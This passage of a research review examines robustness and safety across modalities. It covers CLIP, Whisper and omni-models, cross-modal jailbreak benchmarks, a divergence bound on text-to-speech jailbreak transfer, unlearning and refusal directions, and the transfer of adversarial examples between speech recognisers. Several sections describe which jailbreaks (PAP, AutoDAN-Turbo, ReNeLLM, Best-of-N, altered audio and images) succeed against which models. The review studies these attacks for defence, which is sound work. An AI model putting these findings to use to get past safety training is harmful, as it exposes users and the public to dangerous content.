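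The training objective affected other abilities. CLIP identified car models with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for DINO. When Liu and colleagues connected each network to a language model, the CLIP version scored 7.5 points higher on questions about text in images. Attackers who type a harmful request into an image rely on the model's ability to read it, so the objective could affect how vulnerable a model is to these attacks even if it doesn't affect robustness to natural shifts.

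*AspectCLIP* (2026) adds a term to CLIP's objective to allow for the many ways of describing one image, and reports improvements on three natural distribution shifts. Some of that gain may reflect higher accuracy on unshifted data.

### Failing on the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, a measure of whether two models make the same mistakes. It starts from the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, c_obs. Some of that agreement is luck. If the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

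c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two models are again tested on the same 100 inputs and each fails on 20, their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they have 4 failures in common, they agree on 68 inputs and κ is 0. If they have 15 in common, they agree on 90 inputs and κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Correcting for chance agreement matters most for accurate models. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of inputs by chance (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025).

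A κ of zero shows that two models work differently, but different methods can fail on the same input, so a high κ doesn't prove that the models work the same way.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared 16 convolutional networks with people on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks agreed with each other more than people did. On the line drawings and the mixed pictures, agreement between networks and people was close to chance. Image difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the networks' shared failures, since people would have failed on the same images.

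All 16 networks had supervised training on ImageNet, so the shared failures could have come from the objective or the data. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) changed the objective in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. They compared 24 supervised networks with 8 self-supervised ones, also trained on ImageNet. Error consistency between the two groups was as high as within each group. Most networks in both groups also preferred texture to shape, so they tended to label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. However, the self-supervised networks still needed a final classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, so the two groups shared that supervised step.

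SimCLR was an exception. It handled some kinds of noise much better than the other networks and relied less on texture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from its objective or from its augmentation, the random cropping, recolouring and blurring of its training images.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) includes a comparison that separates the effect of augmentation on texture bias from that of the training objective. Among images where a network correctly named either the shape or the texture, the paper measured how often it named the shape. The rate was 21.9% for an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 and 37.0% for SimCLR, but a supervised ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4%. SimCLR's advantage over ordinary supervised training therefore seems to come from the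 augmentation. The objective had some effect, since three other self-supervised methods ranged from 14.4% to 32.3%.

Augmentation could have a much larger effect. Hermann and colleagues raised a supervised network's figure from 19.5% to 62.2% with recolouring, blur, noise, milder cropping and longer training. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

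Language models also share errors, but the evidence comes from finished models that differ in many ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or architecture, or if both were accurate.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggested overlapping training data as one cause. These correlations are hard to interpret because the study defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If every model answered 50% to every question, their errors would correlate perfectly, however they were trained.

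### CLIP and Whisper

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, can be used to check whether CLIP's pattern holds in another modality. It learned to predict transcripts from 680,000 hours of web audio, with no contrastive matching. The transcripts came with the audio, and some were wrong. Training on plentiful but unreliable labels like these is called weak supervision.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech. On other collections, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other collections.

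The Whisper paper credits the diversity of the data, and the original models were trained without augmentation. The version behind the 55% figure used some augmentation and longer training, so data may not account for the whole figure. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, similarly argues that large and varied data can be a powerful substitute for a complex training objective.

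Whisper's robustness doesn't extend to adversarial examples. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared it with a LibriSpeech-trained model of similar size and accuracy. Whisper was much more robust to random noise, but no more robust to faint noise designed to spoil the transcript. Making Whisper output a particular sentence was somewhat harder, though most of those attacks still worked.

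CLIP has a similar profile. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP beat standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but did worse on average on synthetic shifts and adversarial examples. The weakness to synthetic changes has persisted in large image models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta and found them generally not robust to everyday edits such as compression and brightness changes.

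Whisper and CLIP therefore differ on random noise, where only Whisper improved. Part of the reason may be a minor preprocessing choice. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traced the weakness of CLIP's transformers to noise mainly to the constants that rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Replacing them with another standard set made the models more robust. Someone comparing CLIP training with supervised training could easily mistake the effect of these constants for an effect of the objective or the data.

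The theory of non-robust features explains why web data make models more robust to natural variation but not to adversarial attacks. The web is full of accents, background noise and sketches, so a model trained on it learns to handle them. It contains few perturbations designed to fool a model, so training on it does not penalize the use of patterns that such perturbations can reverse. Adversarial training penalizes the use of these patterns. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that CLIP is highly vulnerable to attack, but that fine-tuning it on adversarial examples makes it more robust, even on datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

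### The same pictures with different pixel values

How well adversarial training works also depends on the data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) starts by comparing handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photos. Ordinary networks are almost equally accurate on both. After adversarial training, however, a network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under attack but only 45.8% of photos, even though the attacker could change the photos much less.

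Digits are nearly black and white, while photos are full of intermediate values. Ding and colleagues therefore increased the contrast of the photos, replacing each pixel value *x* (between 0 and 1) with

sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

At p = 2 the pixels don't change, and larger values push them towards 0 or 1. At p = 16, a pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.91. The photos remained recognisable, and networks with ordinary training were about as accurate on them as before. But the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their accuracy on unattacked photos fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Blurring the digits made robustness harder to achieve. Ding and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same version of the images, so these differences did not come from a distribution shift.

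Higher contrast moves the classes further apart while the attacker's limit stays the same, which may partly explain the differences in robustness. Distance between classes did correlate with robustness, but versions of the digits with equal distances still differed. Ding and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that pixels near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, and they did not find a full explanation.

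Robust accuracy changed by more than 36 points in these experiments, even though the modality, objective, labels and attack limit stayed fixed. A gap between an image dataset and an audio dataset could therefore also come from how their values are distributed rather than from their modality.

### Objective and data as separate causes

The evidence supports splitting "training paradigm" into objective and data. "Contrastive image-text training" names an objective, but in practice it also implies a huge, varied web dataset, and the dataset seems to matter more for robustness to natural shifts. CLIP and Whisper had different objectives, yet both became robust to natural shifts and stayed vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), four CLIP models with the same objective and architecture but different training data had different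 weaknesses.

The training objective still matters, and it may be the most important factor for adversarial examples, since adversarial training helps and more varied data did not protect CLIP or Whisper. Experiments need to record architecture and preprocessing separately, because either can produce a difference that looks like an effect of training.

The training objective can't always be separated from the data. Augmentation changes the data in supervised training, but in SimCLR it also determines which images the network must match, so it is part of the objective. Adversarial training generates new examples during training, and Ding and colleagues showed that its benefit depends heavily on the original ones. Because objective and data can interact, an experiment that varies only one of them may give a different result on another dataset.

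## One model given the same content as text, image and speech

With vision-language models and omni-models, researchers can give one model the same request as typed text, as a picture and as speech. The model's weights and the meaning of the request stay the same, which removes much of the confound between modality and training.

The test does not fully control for training, because safety training usually includes much more text than images or speech. To separate the effect of this imbalance from the effect of the modality itself, researchers add safety training in one modality and test the model in another.

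### How speech and images reach the language model

Developers usually build an omni-model around a language model, which works on vectors (lists of numbers). For text, the model looks up each token in a table that gives its vector. There is no such table for speech. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, describe how an omni-model called Qwen2.5-Omni handles it. Software turns the sound wave into a series of short frames that record the strength of each band of frequencies. A neural network called an audio encoder processes the frames, and a projector converts the result into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. The language model then receives a single sequence,

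M = (t₁, …, tₙ, a₁, …, aₘ),

where each *t* is a text vector and each *a* is an audio vector. It processes both with the same weights.

Developers typically train the encoder and projector first, leaving the language model unchanged. This pushes the speech vectors towards values that the language model can already process. Then they train all the parts together. Older voice systems use a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model receives only the transcript. A spoken jailbreak therefore reaches the language model as the same text a user could have typed, apart from transcription errors.

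Images take a similar route, though the designs vary more. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared three designs in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. In LLaVA-1.5, a small network converts an image encoder's output into vectors that join the text sequence. InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. IDEFICS adds layers throughout its language model that draw on the image.

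In all three designs, the language model writes the answer, whatever the input. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues therefore proposed in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) that making the language model safer with text alone might protect every modality. A weakness in the language model could likewise affect every modality. Both effects depend on how closely the converted speech or image resembles the equivalent text.

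### The same requests in 24 forms

In the widest comparison, *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) produced 972 harmful requests in 24 forms each, including text, images, video, speech and combinations of these. They tested 11 omni-models on the resulting 23,328 inputs, none of which contained a jailbreak. Seven of the models have open weights and four are from Google's Gemini family.

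A model that can't understand a request will look safe, so Pan and colleagues also asked each model to describe what it had received and scored safety only on inputs it had understood. A panel of five language models voted on whether the model understood the input, whether its answer was harmful and whether it refused. People reviewed every 3–2 split. On a sample of 500 responses, the panel agreed with human annotators about harm 89.6% of the time.

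This check means that each form is scored on a different subset of the requests. If a model understands mostly the simpler requests when they come as video, its video score is based on simpler requests than its text score. Small differences between forms are therefore weak evidence that the form itself matters.

Many of the differences were large. All 11 models had their best average safety score on inputs of a single kind and their worst on combinations of text, sound and visuals. (The single-kind average covers images, video and speech as well as text.) The size of the decline varied widely:

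| Model | Harmful responses, one kind of input | Two kinds | Text, sound and visuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

The rate of harmful responses rose by 4 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by more than 40 in MiniCPM-o. Every model received the same 24 forms, so modality alone can't explain the difference. Something about the models must contribute, such as their training, design or size. A model can also be consistent across modalities and still be unsafe. Unified-IO 2 gave harmful responses to more than half the inputs in every group.

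### Plain requests and altered ones

Other studies seem to disagree about how much safety a model loses outside text. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models and three audio models on 1,900 prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the only judge. Some models that refused almost every typed request failed on more than 75% of altered image or audio versions. Failure rates were highest for technical questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. For general harmful requests, most altered recordings succeeded less than 10% of the time.

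Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between plain text and plain speech. They gave five omni-models 100 harmful requests, both typed and read aloud by a synthetic voice. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how specifically and convincingly an answer complies with the request. The average score was 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones.

These results are compatible because the two studies compared different things. Kumar and colleagues compared plain text with altered images and recordings, so the gap they found reflects both the alterations and the change of modality. When they tested unaltered speech, the success rate was near zero for most categories, much as Chen and colleagues found. Technical questions were again the exception, with unaltered speech succeeding 19% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% against GPT-4o's audio version.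 Safety training on those subjects may have carried over less well from text to audio. The evidence for this exception is weaker because it rests on one automated judge and comes from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products.

When researchers attacked both text and audio, text was at least as weak. Chen and colleagues tried three published text jailbreaks as text and as speech, and the average harmfulness score was 0.80 for text and 0.59 for speech. Four attacks designed for audio averaged between 0.23 and 0.62. An evaluator who compared attacked audio only with text without a jailbreak would wrongly conclude that audio was the weak point of these models.

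Although the scores for plain requests were nearly equal, the models refused spoken requests less often. They failed to refuse 10% of typed requests and 26% of spoken ones, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The additional answers to speech contained little harmful information. The models may have misheard the request, answered harmlessly or declined in words that weren't on the list. A study would therefore have reported a clear loss of safety in speech if it counted only refusals, and almost none if it scored only harm.

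Repeated attempts help attackers in all three modalities. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that attack success rose with the number of tries, roughly as a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested text models and disputes the power law.

### A bound on the gap between text and speech

Chen and colleagues also derived a limit on how differently a model can treat typed and spoken versions of the same requests. Consider a layer in the middle or later part of the language model. Typed requests produce a distribution of internal representations at that layer, P_text, and spoken versions produce another, P_audio. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much they differ:

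KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = E[log(P_audio(z) / P_text(z))], averaged over representations *z* drawn from P_audio.

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the divergence is at most δ, then

|Pr(unsafe output from speech) − Pr(unsafe output from text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that if two distributions have a divergence of at most δ, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(δ/2). The rest of the language model processes both kinds of representation in the same way, and applying the same process to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. The limit on the difference between the representations therefore also applies to the outputs.

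For example, if a typed jailbreak works 80% of the time and δ is 0.02, the spoken version must work at least 70% of the time. The bound weakens quickly as δ grows. At δ = 0.5 it allows a gap of 50 percentage points, and from δ = 2 upwards it rules nothing out, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

Chen and colleagues estimated δ for three jailbreaks on two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and InteractiveOmni, using a classifier that distinguishes the representations of typed and spoken requests. The last column below is the typed harmfulness score minus the spoken one.

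| Model | Jailbreak | Divergence | Largest gap allowed | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.47 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.61 |

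The observed figures are differences between average harmfulness scores, while the bound applies to differences between probabilities. The comparison is still reasonable because the same inequality holds for the average of any score from 0 to 1 that depends only on the output. The observed differences satisfy the bound in both cases where it sets a limit, but this is weak confirmation because there are only two cases and the divergences are estimates.

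The table gives mixed support for the broader idea that a closer match between speech and text means more similar behaviour. InteractiveOmni has high divergences and the largest gaps, as expected. But on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM had 15 times the divergence of AutoDAN-Turbo and almost the same gap. When the divergence is high, a small gap is no longer guaranteed, but the gap won't necessarily be large.

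InteractiveOmni refused at most 8% of the spoken jailbreaks, so its lower scores with speech came mostly from less harmful answers rather than refusals. A model that only partly understands spoken requests would behave this way. If that is the cause, improving its understanding of speech could make spoken jailbreaks more dangerous. Chen and colleagues call this the alignment curse, where "alignment" means the match between modalities. The ReNeLLM jailbreak fits this pattern, since switching from text to speech weakened it much less on Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o's audio version, the two newest and most capable models in the study, than on InteractiveOmni.

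The bound applies equally to good behaviour. For plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refused in both text and speech, the divergence on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could also fall below 2. A close match may therefore transfer refusals from text to speech as well as failures. Chen and colleagues present a close match as sufficient for transfer but don't claim it is the only cause. A stronger test would be to train versions of one model with a closer and a looser match and compare their behaviour.

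### Safety training in one modality, tested in another

Chakraborty and colleagues trained two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, to stop giving harmful answers, using text alone. They used unlearning, which tries to remove a behaviour or piece of knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Their training minimised

L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_normal.

L_harm is low when the model is likely to produce the harmful answer, so the minus sign trains the model not to give it. L_refuse rewards a refusal instead, and L_normal penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless prompts. Training changed only the language model's weights.

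The training carried over to images. On one set of attacks that combined images and text, the success rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.9% to 2.1% for LLaVA-1.6. Llama Guard, a language model that labels responses as safe or unsafe, determined which attacks succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images barely changed.

Unlearning with image-text data took over six times as long as unlearning with text, and 28.5% of the same attacks still succeeded against LLaVA-1.5. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that multimodal data brought no added benefit. However, their image-text unlearning used a small dataset with only one style of image. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse, using a more varied image-text dataset, the attack success rate fell to 7.9%, almost as low as with text unlearning. The range of harms in the data therefore seems to have mattered more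 than the modality, as they also noted.

Balaji and colleagues applied the same unlearning method with text and with images, and tested each on the other modality. After the three models were trained to unlearn with text, Llama Guard flagged less than 0.5% of each model's responses to harmful requests in images (0.4% for LLaVA-1.5). After unlearning with images, it flagged 13.9% of LLaVA-1.5's responses to typed requests (down from 36.1%), 9.7% of IDEFICS's (down from 31.9%) and 2.8% of InstructBLIP's (down from 15.3%). Unlearning with images therefore made the models safer with text, but less reliably than unlearning with text made them safer with images.

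Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one combines images with text. InstructBLIP's 32 vectors may link the two more tightly than LLaVA's simple conversion does. This is only a plausible guess, because there were just three models and their image encoders also differed. The two directions are also hard to compare because they used different training data and different tests (500 images in one direction and 72 typed prompts in the other).

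They also tried unlearning with images while changing only one part of each model. Changes to the language model affected responses to typed requests, but changes to the image encoder or the connecting layers did not. This is consistent with the architecture, since a typed request never passes through the image encoder.

The 0.4% result did not hold up in a wider test. Balaji and colleagues showed 90 new images of written requests to the models that had undergone text unlearning. Llama Guard flagged 16% to 39% of the responses, depending on the model, and 58% to 69% contained no refusal phrase. The earlier test had also used pictures of text, but in a single style, whereas the new set covered 11 types of attack. Text unlearning therefore protected the models against one style of written image but not against written images in general. The new set varied the wording as well as the appearance,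 so some of the unlearned behaviour may have returned because of the wording.

The true rate of harmful answers probably lies between the Llama Guard and refusal-phrase figures, which for LLaVA-1.5 are 13.9% and 40.3% on the same test. Llama Guard's figure is probably too low. Three people labelled a sample of 175 responses, and Llama Guard had missed about half of those they judged unsafe, including 74% of the unsafe ones from models that had been through unlearning. Searching for refusal phrases probably overstates the rate because it counts garbled output as a successful attack.

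The same uncertainty affects the remedy Balaji and colleagues propose, which limits unlearning to the parts of the language model that most influence the other modality. It cut LLaVA-1.5's rate on typed requests from 13.9% to 1.4% as measured by Llama Guard, but the share of responses without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3% to 43.1%.

Pan and colleagues tested whether safety training has to match the modality of the request. They trained copies of MiniCPM-o on two text datasets and two image-text datasets. These are the harmful-response rates on inputs that the model understood:

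| Safety training added | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (image-text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (image-text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Training on any of the datasets helped with every form of input. Training on text still left large gaps on the other forms of input, but training on image-text data closed most of the gap for images, as mismatched generalization predicts.

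But the image-text datasets also beat the text datasets on speech, although they contain no speech. Something other than a matching modality must have helped, perhaps the choice of harmful requests or the way the datasets present them. To control for content, Pan and colleagues converted one text dataset and one image-text dataset into four forms each, and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Training in the same form as the test was only slightly better than training on the original dataset, so most of the benefit carried over from one form to another.

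Matching the form helped least when a request combined text, speech and an image. Pan and colleagues suggest that recognising harm requires harder reasoning as inputs become more complex, so the same amount of training helps less.

### Refusal signals learned from text

If safety training carries over between modalities, the model may use the same internal signal to refuse in each of them. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for such a signal in five vision-language models. They recorded each model's activations at a given layer for typed prompts that it refused and for typed prompts that it accepted, then subtracted the averages:

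d = μ_refused − μ_accepted.

The result is a refusal direction: moving a model's activations along it makes a refusal more likely. D'Incà and colleagues then amplified this text-derived direction in three of the models and asked them to caption safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe images than the safe ones.

However, harmless images often triggered refusals too. At one layer of Gemma 3, amplifying the direction led the model to refuse 96.4% of safe images. Image activations pointed towards refusal whatever the image showed. To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues measured the average activation for randomly coloured images with no content and subtracted it.

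With this correction and two other refinements, the method raised refusal rates for unsafe images in all five models, from 0.2–22.9% to 43–79%, and no model refused more than 10.3% of safe images. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. The same text-derived direction also increased refusals of harmful videos in all four models tested. The rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL 3.5.

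The method amplifies the signal only when the corrected activations already point towards refusal. The unsafe images must therefore have already triggered part of the signal, but too weakly to cause a refusal. This suggests that these models internally separate many unsafe images from safe ones but don't turn this distinction into a refusal.

Amplification can also reduce a model's usefulness. Four of the models kept their accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, partly because it refused harmless questions.

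### Failures that come from the combination

Some requests are harmful only because of what the text and image mean together. For example, a question about how to use an object may be harmless until the photo shows what the object is. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the danger, and to 53.3% when only the image did.

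They then examined 200 of the model's failures. In 37%, the model did not address the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it addressed that part but did not account for what it implied, for example by identifying a weapon and then giving the advice anyway. Better image recognition would help only with the first group.

Text-derived signals also helped here. Xiao and colleagues took each model's average activation on harmful text it had refused and subtracted its average on risky combinations it had answered. Adding this difference to the activations made both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 more likely to refuse risky combinations. At some layers the effect was much stronger on risky inputs than on harmless ones. The models can therefore use what they learned from text to refuse these requests, but the image often fails to trigger a refusal.

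The language model's failures thus carry over to an added modality when the model understands the new input and represents it much as it would the equivalent text. Speech in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B comes closest to this case, and text jailbreaks are a good starting point for testing such a model. Refusals carry over too, so a new modality isn't automatically less safe.

Failures are specific to a modality when the model understands harmful requests in that modality but doesn't refuse them as it would in another. Many of these failures come from a gap in safety training, since further training cut MiniCPM-o's harmful responses to images from 62% to about 14%. The gap looks like a difference between modalities only because developers trained the model more thoroughly in one than in another.

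Other failures depend more on the input itself. Altering the pitch of a recording has no direct equivalent in typed text, and when a harmful meaning is split between a photo and a question, the model must combine the two to detect the harm. Even after image-text safety training, MiniCPM-o gave harmful responses to 20% to 25% of requests combining text, speech and an image, compared with about 6% of text-only requests.

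## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Attack transfer tests whether two models fail on the same inputs. It also matters in practice because attackers often can't see inside the model they want to fool, so they have to build the attack on another one.

An attack made for one model that also works on another is strong evidence that the two share a weakness. The attacker uses only the first model, so if the attack also makes the second fail, and random changes of the same size don't, both models must respond to the same pattern in the input. The evidence is stronger for a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong output. Two speech recognisers might both mishear a noisy recording, but they are very unlikely to both transcribe it as the same unrelated sentence by coincidence.

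A failure to transfer is much weaker evidence that two models have separate weaknesses, because an attack usually exploits only one of many weaknesses. Suppose that 1,000 small changes to a recording would fool model A, and that 100 of them would also fool model B. An attacker who looks only at A and takes the first change that works has a 10% chance of finding one that fools both, so the attack will usually fail on B even though the models share 100 weaknesses.

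### Speech recognisers

Adversarial examples have long transferred between image classifiers, but they seemed not to transfer between speech recognisers. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, includes an experiment with nine copies of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that learns from transcribed recordings. The copies differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. The researchers made 17,243 altered versions of 98 recordings, each intended to make one copy transcribe a chosen sentence, such as "open the door". None of them produced the chosen sentence on another copy. Giving the copies the same seed made no difference, because graphics processors also introduce small random variations during training.

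Some attacks did transfer when the target sentence was easier. When it was the recogniser's second-ranked transcription of the original recording, 6.5% of the faint alterations and 40% of the louder ones worked on other copies of the recogniser.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggested that the harder attacks had failed because they fitted DeepSpeech too closely. It pointed to an earlier attack that had transferred from Kaldi, an open recogniser, to a commercial one from iFlytek. *The Faults in our ASRs* had explained that transfer differently, suggesting that iFlytek may have been using a fine-tuned version of Kaldi.

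Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested whether audio itself was what kept attacks from transferring between models. With DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser for nine spoken digits. They trained five copies, measured targeted transfer between them, and then repeated this, changing one part of the system at a time.

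| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of digits instead of audio | 19% |
| No hand-designed sound features | 60% |
| No recurrent layer (which carries information forward through the recording) | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

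Attacks on images transferred less than attacks on audio. If a special property of audio were preventing transfer, the image attacks should have transferred more. The image test doesn't represent images in general, though, because the researchers had to turn each picture into one long line of pixels to suit a network designed for sound. The audio tests are more informative. Changing the architecture and the kind of output moved transfer anywhere from 4% to 99%. But these were toy models, and the same changes had no effect on DeepSpeech.

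### Self-supervised speech models

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) found the first sign that training matters. It tested versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before developers fine-tune it on transcripts. Success was measured by the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack and zero means the model produced the sentence perfectly. The rate was at least 85% between supervised recognisers, which is almost no transfer. Between two wav2vec 2.0 models, it was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other. Those two models came from the same pretrained weights, which could explain the lower rates. An attack from a larger model with different starting weights still reached 63%, but the rate for the reverse attack was 91%.

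Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested the idea on more models. They altered 85 recordings to fool two self-supervised recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third to select the best versions. They then gave the same recordings to 12 other models. They defined targeted success as

max(1 − WER, 0),

where WER is the word error rate against the attacker's sentence. A score of 60% therefore means that roughly 60% of the attacker's words came out right, not that 60% of the recordings worked. The last column below is the word error rate against what the speaker really said, capped at 100%.

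| Models tested | Number | Targeted success | Errors in the true transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained on the same kind of data as the source models | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other or additional data | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–7.5% | 63–91% |

The four models without self-supervised pretraining almost never produced the attacker's words, but they got most of the speaker's words wrong on the altered speech. Their error rates on unaltered speech were 2% to 22%. They probably share some weaknesses with the source models, but not enough for an attacker to control their output.

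This comparison has several confounds. Like the source models, the six most vulnerable models had all learned from LibriSpeech or Libri-Light, and their architecture was nearly the same. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models with 60,000, 960 or zero hours of pretraining. They scored characters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20% this way, so only higher scores indicate transfer.

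Attacks built on fully fine-tuned pretrained models scored 25% to 47% on models that were pretrained separately, but only 7% to 11% on models without pretraining. Attacks built on one of the two models without pretraining scored 19% to 23% on the other, which is about the level of chance.

Shared recordings alone can't explain this gap. An attack built on a large model scored 47% on a smaller pretrained model and 11% on a model of that smaller size without pretraining. All three had learned from the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so the difference came from the training method. Pretraining data also seems to matter. In the test of 12 models, a large wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on LibriSpeech scored 51%, while one pretrained on Common Voice scored 20%. However, the Common Voice model was also less accurate on LibriSpeech and was fine-tuned on different data.

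Accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation. The models without pretraining got 9% to 11% of words wrong on ordinary speech, compared with 2% to 3% for the fully fine-tuned pretrained models. Olivier and colleagues therefore added pretrained models with only ten hours or one hour of fine-tuning, which got 11% and 25% of words wrong. Attacks from the large models still scored 37% to 43% on these, so low accuracy doesn't explain why the models without pretraining were hard to attack. But attacks built on these less accurate models scored at most 13% on the large ones, so low accuracy could explain why the models without pretraining were poor sources of attacks.

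Results can also depend on the direction of the test. Attacks from a large HuBERT model scored 59% on a smaller data2vec model, while attacks from data2vec scored 15% on HuBERT, no better than chance. A researcher who tested only the data2vec attacks on HuBERT would have wrongly concluded that the two models had separate weaknesses.

Olivier and colleagues explain the effect of pretraining with the theory of non-robust features. A model needs only some of the patterns in a recording to transcribe it, so two supervised models can rely on different ones. Self-supervised training makes a model predict hidden parts of the recording, which requires many more patterns, so separately trained models should share more of them. Olivier and colleagues did not measure this overlap.

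Experiments also tested whether an attack with a more specific target needs more overlap between models to transfer. On CIFAR-10 photos, an attack that aimed for one chosen label transferred more than 30% of the time. When the attack had to put several labels in a chosen order, transfer fell to about the 10% expected by chance. In speech, an attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript transferred 18% of the time between five small speech recognisers. Part of the old contrast in transfer rates between images and speech therefore came from comparing a choice among ten labels with a choice among all possible sentences.

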